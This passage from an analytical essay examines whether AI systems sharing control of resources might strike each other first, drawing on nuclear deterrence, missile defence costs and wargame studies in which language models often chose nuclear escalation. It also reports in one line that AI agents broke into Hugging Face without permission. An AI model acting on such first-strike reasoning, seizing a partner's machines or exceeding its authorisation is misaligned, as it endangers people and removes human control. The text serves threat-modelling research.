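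China is already building a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes the network as a challenge to American and allied submarines. If Stefanick is right, it would probably do more to protect Chinese submarines near the coast than to find American ones in the open ocean.

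An AI system may be harder to hide than a submarine. A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A stored copy is easier to hide, but it needs working hardware before it can retaliate.

### Finding missile trucks

Trucks that carry missiles travel on roads, where satellites can see them. The most useful sensor is synthetic aperture radar, which produces images through cloud and at night. MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* simulated groups of radar satellites and the attacks their data would allow. Tracking the trucks took 50 or more satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, but the trucks' owner could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, had also doubted that American radar satellites could track China's trucks if China took simple precautions.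 But he didn't think the trucks were sure to survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, so neither country could be completely confident of the outcome.

In Pimpale's account of how the contest might develop, the defender first covers its roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar. The attacker switches to ordinary cameras, which can see through the mesh by day in clear weather, and the defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker then develops a laser that detects exhaust gas leaking from the covered roads, so the defender has to seal them or redesign its trucks to run on electricity. The later steps would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one, but the first steps take only months. The attacker's best chance is therefore after its satellites are working but before the defender has covered its roads.

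If AI made MacDonald's satellites ten times cheaper, more countries could afford them, but mesh would still block their radar. AI could also help the attacker tell real trucks from decoys. Suppose B has 100 real trucks and 900 decoys, and A's software dismisses 90 per cent of the decoys but wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the real trucks. A then has to hit 185 objects instead of 1,000, but the five real trucks it dismissed survive with their missiles. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the same technologies that expose mobile weapons could also help the weapons' owners deceive an attacker, communicate and detect an attack.

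### Destroying everything together

A must also destroy what it has found before B can fire it. Many nuclear states could launch on warning, firing back after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. Pimpale points out that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and he estimates in his longer article that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. But he considers coordination the biggest uncertainty in a surprise strike. A would have to prepare its submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles for months, and a single leak could put B on alert. With an automated force, A could keep the plan secret more easily because fewer people would need to know it.

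No country has tried to disarm a major nuclear power, but two attacks in June 2025 show what surprise can achieve against exposed forces. On 1 June, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Preparations took about a year and a half. According to the security service, people flew the drones remotely, and software could take over if a drone lost its signal.

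Ukraine claimed its drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers mainly at two of the five bases Ukraine had targeted. At another, the attack failed when the truck carrying the drones caught fire.

The raid did not end Russia's bombing of Ukraine. Five days later, Russia attacked with more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles, and its bombers kept launching cruise missiles in the following months. Ukraine had not attacked Russia's land-based or submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The raid is good evidence that cheap drones can destroy aircraft parked in the open, but it provides little evidence about hidden or hardened weapons. AI systems that shared warehouses and delivery vehicles could place weapons near each other's machines much more easily than Ukraine could smuggle drones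 into Russia.

Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June came closer to an attempt to prevent retaliation. About 200 aircraft took part, and Israeli agents attacked air defences and missile launchers with weapons they had smuggled into Iran. The first strikes killed the head of Iran's armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the head of the Guards' missile force. Iran appointed successors and fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening. It launched more than 500 over twelve days and killed about 30 people.

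On the fourth day, Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. Outsiders could not easily check this. Iran fired fewer missiles at a time as the war went on, which fits the claim, but it may also have been saving them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which independently assessed the damage to nuclear sites, reported in the first days that Israel had destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's electricity supply. It saw no sign at first of a direct hit on the underground enrichment hall there, and no damage at Fordow, a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain. The opening strikes therefore did not end Iran's ability to retaliate or its nuclear programme.

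But Israel attacked even though it expected retaliation, presumably because it thought it could bear the losses. A co-ruler could reason the same way.

### Whether interceptors can become cheaper than missiles

Missile defence has traditionally been too expensive to stop a large attack. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. After a first strike, the attacker needs interceptors to stop the victim's missiles, so this difference in cost protects the victim's ability to retaliate.

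Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. If only the leading country benefits, its interceptors might become cheaper than its rival's missiles. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

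The table shows what happens when A buys interceptors to stop B's missiles.

| Fall in the cost of A's interceptors | Fall in the cost of B's missiles | What A must spend for each dollar B spends |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 |
| Tenfold | None | $1 |
| Hundredfold | None | $0.10 |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | $10 |
| Hundredfold | Tenfold | $1 |

When both sides get the cheaper production, A is back at the original cost ratio. To reverse the ratio, A's costs have to fall by more than ten times as much as B's. Two AI systems with the same designs and similar factories would be in the fourth row. One could still gain an advantage over an equally capable partner by running most of the factories.

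Cheaper production on both sides can make retaliation stronger. Suppose A has 1,000 interceptors that each stop one missile, and B launches 1,100 missiles, so 100 get through. If both can make ten times as many weapons for the same money, A has 10,000 interceptors, B launches 11,000 missiles and 1,000 get through. The same proportion gets through, but B can do far more damage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, by contrast, larger forces on both sides eventually let the defender close every gap.

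The tenfold forecast is also ambitious. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay to make and launch their products, which accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, so total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

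Pimpale argues that much of this cost is also intellectual labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over few units. But in his longer article he acknowledges that manufacturing also depends on unwritten knowledge, which AI may struggle to learn.

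### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of reach

Pimpale suggests that an attacker could use about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground. An interceptor in orbit would try to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads and decoys. The United States is considering such weapons for Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025.

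At any moment, most of these interceptors are over the wrong part of the world. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a country would need. An interceptor's reach is roughly

speed × (the missile's burn time − the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor).

Stein and colleagues consider 4 kilometres per second the most feasible speed, and 45 seconds is the longest of the three release times they use. The results below come from a simplified version of their calculation, which assumes that the interceptors are spread evenly around the globe and that all the missiles are launched from one place.

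| Missile | Time available before interception is too late | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18, as supporters of interceptors assumed in 1990 | 600 seconds | 2,220 km | 33 |
| SS-18, estimated burn time | about 250 seconds | 820 km | 240 |
| Russian Topol, launched from a truck | 186 seconds | 560 km | 510 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km | 3,400 |

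The 1990 figure included the time the missile took to release its warheads, so an interceptor that arrived near the end of that period would have been too late to stop most of them. The last row shows one way to defeat the system. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds if it accepted a smaller payload.

In May 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a missile defence system with 7,800 interceptors in orbit. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the interceptors would cost $743 billion over 20 years, out of a total of about $1.2 trillion. By the simplified calculation, about 15 of them could reach a group of Topols launched together from one place, so putting one more in reach would cost almost $50 billion. Even if that cost fell a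 hundredfold, B would have the advantage if it could add a missile for less than about $500 million.

If A's first strike destroyed 95 per cent of B's 300 missiles, 15 would survive, and they could all be on one submarine. Fifteen interceptors would stop them only if every interceptor hit. The same defence would do better against missiles on trucks scattered across a large country, because different interceptors would be in reach of each truck. About 200 of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be in reach of a Topol launch site, or 30 if B switched to fast-burning missiles.

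Interceptors this close to Earth also fall out of orbit. Stein and colleagues estimate that the owner would have to replace about a fifth of them each year, or 20,000 for Pimpale's system. Automated factories could make this affordable, but they would have to keep producing for as long as A wanted protection.

Automated decisions would also help A. If the release time fell from 45 to 15 seconds, A would need about 1,400 interceptors in orbit, instead of 3,400, to have one within reach of a fast-burning missile. Stein and colleagues warn that this would leave almost no time to decide, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Two AI systems might accept decisions that fast, but a mistake could start a war that neither wanted.

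Other estimates are more pessimistic. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft says the United States might need as many as 1,000 interceptors in orbit for every missile fired. The CBO concluded that the system it priced could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. This conclusion does not settle whether the system could stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike. The CBO added that the strategic consequences would depend on how adversaries perceived and responded to the system.

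### Taking the stake in working order

A co-ruler that attacks out of greed wants its partner's property and needs that property to keep working, whereas a nuclear power that attacks another may want only to remove a threat.

B could remove that motive by making enough of its machines unusable on capture. If A and B each hold half, and A has a 90 per cent chance of winning but loses 0.15 in the fighting, A gains by attacking only if more than 44 per cent of B's half still works afterwards. B therefore needs to reliably ruin only a little more than half of its machines.

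Better weapons would reduce the damage A itself causes. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could cut deaths from a nuclear first strike from millions to tens of thousands. But accuracy would not stop B from wrecking its own property. Intercepting missiles can also damage the stake. Stein and colleagues note that when an interceptor hits a missile's booster, the warhead may survive and fall short of its target. In a war over shared territory, it might land on something A hoped to keep.

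Chip plants would be the hardest part of the stake to capture intact. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would be unable to run the company's factories because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but accidents show that such plants are delicate. In June 2019, a power cut of about 13 minutes at a memory-chip complex in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for weeks.

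The power supply is also easy to damage. In 2013, gunmen with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and repairs took almost a month. The atomic energy agency warned that the loss of electricity at Natanz might have damaged the underground centrifuges, even though it had seen no direct hit on them.

Data centres would probably survive better. Servers can restart after a power cut, and an attacker could capture one building even if the defender had destroyed another. B could still erase, lock or damage the machines. A captured data centre also loses value if nobody can make replacement chips. Suppose the chips last five years and A values each year at 90 per cent of the one before. Five years of use are then worth 41 per cent as much as permanent use. If the war destroyed the only chip plants and A could not rebuild them, its own half would wear out too,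 and attacking would be worth only 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.15 = 0.22.

AI could weaken this restraint by making factories quick to rebuild. But if A could build new plants and data centres cheaply, it would have less reason to seize B's. The danger would be greatest where A could repair what it captured but could not easily make more, for example when land or electricity is scarce.

### Signs that retaliation is becoming unreliable

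A navy could test submarine detection on its own fleet. If a team with no inside information could follow every missile submarine at sea for weeks, in all weather and despite decoys, the country could no longer count on its submarines to retaliate. Governments would probably keep such a result secret, so outsiders would have to watch for changes in behavior, such as the United States moving its submarines into guarded waters near home, or Russia and China keeping more missile trucks on patrol in peacetime. But Pimpale expects states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe AI may threaten their deterrents, so such changes could reflect fear more than real weakness. A clearer sign would be new sensors entering service faster than rivals could find ways to hide their weapons from them.

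In missile defence, the warning sign would be a long fall in the price governments pay to put one more interceptor within reach of a missile, to below what a rival pays to add a missile and its launcher. Tests would also have to show that interceptors could stop several fast-burning missiles launched together without notice. There is little sign of this so far. In April 2026, the general in charge of Golden Dome told Congress that the final design might leave out interceptors in space, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

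Researchers could test AI systems more directly. A third party could hide a reserve of drones and computers for one system and let another search for it. Researchers could then give the searcher a damaged chip plant or data centre to restore without the previous operator's help, and measure how much was working after a month and after a year. Under the assumptions above, retaliation would be unreliable if the searcher regularly found the whole reserve, and the searcher would gain from seizure if it could also keep more than 44 per cent of its partner's property running.

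## How language models act when they can strike first

An AI system that could find its partner's whole reserve would still have to choose to attack. The bargaining model assumes that a party attacks when it expects to gain and otherwise keeps the peace. Researchers have tested language models in games where they run invented countries, and the models often attack. But the rules of these games usually reward attacking, which makes the results hard to interpret.

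*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight nations. The models tended to escalate even from a neutral start, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

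In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose the action from 30 descriptions that ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the added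 severity was accidental.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
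|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The bargaining model would predict this choice, because a party that gets nothing from peace gains from any attack that is reasonably likely to succeed and whose losses it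 can bear.

The games with deadlines also had different stories, and in several the country's survival was at stake, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of a first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

That scenario is the closest Payne comes to testing a first-strike advantage. He told the models that the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 because its chance to act first seemed to be disappearing. Claude identified the intelligence as only moderately reliable. It first pulled its forces back, then gradually increased the pressure, and won.

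But the advantage existed mainly in the story. In every scenario, both sides moved at the same time and the scoring rewarded the side that escalated further. A strike big enough to win also ended the game before the other side could respond, so the threat of retaliation gave the models little reason to avoid one. The side Payne had named as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which he interprets as a modest first-mover advantage. If both sides were equally likely to win each game, the named aggressor would still win at least 10 of 18 about 41 per cent of the time.

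The models explained their choices in terms of credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity. In every game about a rising and a declining power, they argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, which is the preventive motive. But in its explanations Claude cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again, so Payne's wording may have suggested the argument.

In Payne's game, threats rarely calmed an opponent. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. This refusal would be dangerous if it carried over to shared rule, where a frightened co-ruler can sometimes do better by conceding than by fighting or waiting. But conceding in the game mostly lost territory and gained nothing in return, so the models may have refused simply because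 they understood the rules.

### When the victim cannot retaliate

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation by giving nuclear weapons to only one of two fictional countries, Alpha. Touchent scripted nine rounds of escalation and asked a model to advise Alpha in the tenth and last. Launching guarantees Alpha a win. In one version Alpha is losing and can win only by launching, in another the two countries are level, and in the third Alpha will win whatever it does. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which each model recommended launching when prompted in English.

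| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

Several models launched less often when they had less to gain, as a party that weighs gains and losses would. Haiku broke this pattern by launching more often when level than when losing. Opus is the most interesting case for co-rulers because it never attacked when the sides were level, although the bargaining model predicts an attack there, since war carries no penalty for Alpha in this game. Something other than the payoffs restrained Opus, but it mostly lost that restraint when it was losing.

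GPT-5.2 launched every time in Touchent's game, even when Alpha was sure to win anyway, yet it never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. The possibility of retaliation might explain the difference, but so might the many other differences between the games. Touchent also told the models their leadership expected them to win, and presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

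### A bare choice between attacking and waiting

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests models in an abstract game without countries or weapons. Two copies of a model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each player are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin ran 20 games per model in each of four versions, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, for a total of 320 games.

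| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

The results for games with a known ending fit standard game theory. In the last period, attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Three-quarters of these games ended in the first period. Even Sonnet, which never started a war in the ordinary two-player game, always started one when it knew the game's length.

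When the game's length was unknown, the models disagreed about what the rules implied. GPT-5 argued that attacking avoids the worst outcome. Sonnet argued that an attack gives up a long series of good periods for one slightly better period. Sonnet's argument works only because the attacker gets nothing after the game ends. An AI system that seized a shared network would keep it, and Fearon's model includes that gain in every later period. Chupilkin's game may therefore make peace look easier to sustain than it would be between co-rulers.

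It is also unclear how much the messages themselves reduced war. Almost the whole reduction came in the first period, when wars fell from 51 of 80 games to 33 of 80, but players could not read each other's messages until the second period. The models must have been responding to the expectation of being able to talk or to the changed wording of the instructions. Once they were talking, some proposed useful rules, such as announcing any attack one round in advance.

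The third player made war more likely, but it could not protect a victim. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a third co-ruler could help by intervening or withholding a key.

### Calculation, imitation or artefact

The clearest sign of strategic calculation is that all four models Chupilkin tested went to war every time they knew when the game would end. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is further evidence. But a model may write out a calculation without basing its decision on it. When Sonnet 4.6 advised a winning Alpha in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 where the reasoning contained none. Touchent notes that the model produces the reasoning and the decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

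Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation, because the models learned from a great deal of writing about war. Payne modelled his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. One has a young, Harvard-educated president who is afraid of looking weak, and the other has a party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. A model could easily recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev in these leaders and continue the story.

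Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever country it led, and that models copying the Cold War would have avoided nuclear use. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply replaying history, but weaker evidence that they weren't imitating what people wrote about the period. Payne suggests that they may have learned from strategic literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

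Changing the language of the prompt is another way to look for learned associations. When Touchent gave the models the same strategic situation in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93 to 17 per cent when the sides were level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53 to 13 per cent when Alpha was winning. The payoffs had not changed, so calculation alone cannot explain these drops. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. However, five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

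Chupilkin's results show that a model can attack without a war story. The models may still have been imitating game theory textbooks, which contain almost exactly this game. Gemini's explanations used the textbook argument about a known ending.

Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason in English, in a prompt already written in English, its launch rate for a winning Alpha rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

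Scoring probably matters too. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models about 76 escalation scenarios in which nobody kept score. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and none chose actual use in more than 1.9 per cent. Both this study and Payne's included GPT-5.2. The scenarios differed in other ways, but the contrast with nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games suggests that his rules produced much of that use.

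Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. A single game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would usually act.

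Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that some models respond to incentives to strike first. The evidence is much weaker on how often two models would fight over something they shared, because changing the story, the scoring or the language can change the result.

### The promise to keep humans in control

How language models act could matter even if governments never let them decide whether to start a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions, but they think models could still influence those decisions through the assessments and options that reach leaders.

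The objection does not apply to AI co-rulers, because a government's promise restrains its own officials and co-rulers have no government above them. A system could also become a co-ruler without ever controlling a nuclear weapon, for example by running data centres. And systems can attack without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The objection does limit what the wargames can show. A model that gives nuclear advice to an imaginary president is playing an assigned role, while a co-ruler would be acting for itself, with goals that these games don't measure. The studies also used models older than GPT-6 Astra.

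### An experiment on the stability condition

None of these experiments varies the reward for striking first separately from the losses war causes, although the bargaining model predicts that peace depends on which is larger. Researchers could test this with two models that each control half of a set of computers and earn points by running tasks on them. Both models would choose peace or attack at the same time. A model that attacked alone would win with a probability the researchers set, and each would have an even chance if both attacked. The winner would take all the computers, but each side would lose a fixed number of points in any war.

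The table shows how much a side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, as a fraction of the whole stake.

| First-strike advantage | War costs each side 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

A risk-neutral model should attack wherever the number is positive, and elsewhere only if it fears its partner enough.

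The four cells with −0.05 measure that fear. An unprovoked attack loses the same amount in each, but the cells differ in how likely the partner must be to attack before attacking first is justified. With no first-strike advantage, no amount of fear justifies an attack. With advantages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the thresholds are 33, 20 and 11 per cent. If the researchers tell a model that its partner attacks 15 per cent of the time, the model should attack only when the advantage is 0.8. At 25 per cent, it should attack when the advantage is 0.4 or 0.8.

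To look for imitation, the researchers would run every cell with three descriptions of the same game: two nuclear states, two operators of a data centre, and two players with neutrally labelled options. They would also vary the wording and the order of the options. A hundred games per cell would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the full set would take 4,800 games for each pair of models. In separate runs, they should ask the models which choice earns more, because an attack by a model that misread the rules is weak evidence about its aims.

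Further versions could test retaliation and deadlines. Instead of a certain loss of 0.15, a war could carry a one-in-three chance of a 0.45 loss. The average loss is the same, so a risk-neutral model would treat the two alike, while a cautious one would attack less often when the loss was uncertain. In games with many rounds, some pairs would know when the game would end and others would not, and a winner would keep the machines for all the remaining rounds.

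A model may care little about points, and it may realise it is being tested. A more realistic version would give two models real machines on an isolated network and long assignments that require them, and would let either model revoke the other's access. If attacks in all these versions depended on the numbers, reducing the first-strike advantage should help keep such systems at peace. If they depended on the story instead, developers would have to rely mainly on training to make the systems safe.
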